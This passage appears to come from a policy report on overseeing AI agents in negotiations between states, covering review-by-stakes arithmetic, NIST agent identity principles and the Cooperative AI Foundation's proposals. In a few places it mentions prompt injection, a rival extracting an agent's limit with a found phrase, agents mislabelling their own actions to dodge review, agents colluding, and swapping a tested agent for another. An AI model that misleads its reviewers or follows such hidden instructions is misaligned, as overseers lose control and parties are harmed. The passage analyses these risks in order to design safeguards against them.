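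A ministry can measure how often its officials catch errors by planting some. Say it hides 40 in a month's drafts, and officials working at their normal pace catch 14, while colleagues with no time limit catch 36. Workload then accounts for 22 of the misses, so the ministry should send each reviewer fewer drafts or add reviewers. To catch the other four, it needs better tools or more expertise.

Reviewing fewer actions more carefully may also prevent more harm. Suppose downstream's agents take 1,000 actions a month, of which 950 are small, such as moving a canal's timetable by a day, and 50 are large, such as an offer for the reservoir. Nineteen small actions each contain an error that costs 2,000, and one large action contains an error that costs 500,000. An official has 100 hours for review, and we assume she catches 40 per cent of errors when she spends six minutes on an action and 90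 per cent when she spends two hours.

| Policy | Time per reviewed action | Expected cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | – | 538,000 |
| Review everything | 6 minutes | 322,800 |
| Review only large actions | 2 hours | 88,000 |

The catch rates are invented, but reviewing by stakes would remain better under quite different assumptions. Its advantage does depend on how accurately the actions are sorted. If a fifth of the large errors ended up among the small actions, the expected cost would rise to 178,000. Reviewing everything would become the better policy only if more than half of the large errors ended up there. Ordinary software should sort the actions by fixed criteria, such as how much money is involved and whether officials can reverse the action, because an agent that labelled its own actions could mislabel the ones that most needed review.

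Small errors can also add up, because copies of one agent tend to repeat the same mistake. If all 950 small actions contained that mistake, the total cost would be 1.9 million. The official should therefore check a few small actions at random. If one in ten contained the mistake, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one case. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep their skills.

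Competition could still weaken these rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, an account of a 2024 researchers' retreat, predicted that reduced oversight would bring competitive advantages. If upstream's agent answers within a minute and downstream's waits a day for approval, downstream's officials may feel pressure to drop the approval requirement. A waiting period that applies to both sides removes most of the advantage of answering first.

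### Standards and trials so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link that action to a person's approval in a tamper-proof log, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

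They received more than 600 responses. In October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. In the reservoir talks, this could mean a simple program that won't sign any deal priced above the ceiling, even if a hidden instruction has led the agent to accept it.

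NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announced a November session, still described the agent identity demonstration as a planned project. Booth and colleagues limited the first effort to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The early results should therefore help ministries under one cabinet more than states that distrust each other.

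The Cooperative AI Foundation published broader proposals in September 2026, based on a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
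- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which the agents act.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

Governments could start with purchasing, since a ministry can refuse to buy an agent that lacks its own identity and readable logs. Liability and insurance may influence suppliers but put little pressure on a foreign state. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a follow-up seminar on who should carry out the five actions, so that question was still open.

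Several of these controls already work in business. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and both banks recognise when an agent, not the cardholder, has made a purchase. In a 2025 trial, 13 banks in the payments network Swift improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Stock exchanges have long used automatic trading pauses. In each case the participants had already accepted a common operator's rules.

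AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of every step that agents take within a single organisation. Three controls for agents that work across organisations remain mostly proposals: logs that two organisations can join, a final exchange of terms between agents, and joint testing before deployment. Engineers could build these largely from established parts. Researchers already test agents together, for example in the 2024 Concordia contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation helped organise, but none of these trials involved the agents of two governments.

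### Why rival states might refuse

The upstream state would learn from a full log that the downstream state had authorised 60, and could use that in the next talks. The log might also reveal which intelligence reports the agent had read. The two states could share only the messages that both have seen, but those wouldn't show why an agent changed its offer.

As a compromise, the two states could exchange fingerprints of their logs every evening. These codes reveal nothing useful about the entries, but neither state could later rewrite its log without the other noticing. In a dispute, each could disclose only the relevant entries. Either state could still refuse, though that might make the other suspicious.

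Joint testing is riskier. Upstream could run a thousand practice rounds, find a phrase that makes downstream's agent reveal its limit, and save that phrase for the real talks. A state could also submit a well-behaved agent for testing and use a different one later. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent can do something harmful, but no number of tests can prove that it can't if the other side has reason to hide that ability. Honest incident reports have a similar drawback, because a rival who reads how a prompt injection succeeded can learn how to repeat it.

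Someone would have to issue the certificates that identify agents. Websites can get theirs from Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that almost everyone accepts, but Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and a state would be unlikely to trust an issuer that its rival could control. Two states could manage without a global issuer if their foreign ministries exchanged public keys in person. This would be harder for a commission with forty members, each running many agents.

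Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests learning from maritime law, which requires countries to cooperate, and using the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point for similar agreements on agents. The maritime comparison is useful only up to a point, because a ship is hard to hide and eventually has to enter a port, where officials can inspect it, while a state can delete an agent and start another within seconds.

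Rivals could begin with the controls that reveal the least information, such as signed messages, agreed definitions, and a form that officials on both sides confirm before a deal takes effect. They could add a waiting period, but the downstream side would still be relying on the upstream side to leave the gates alone until the period ended.
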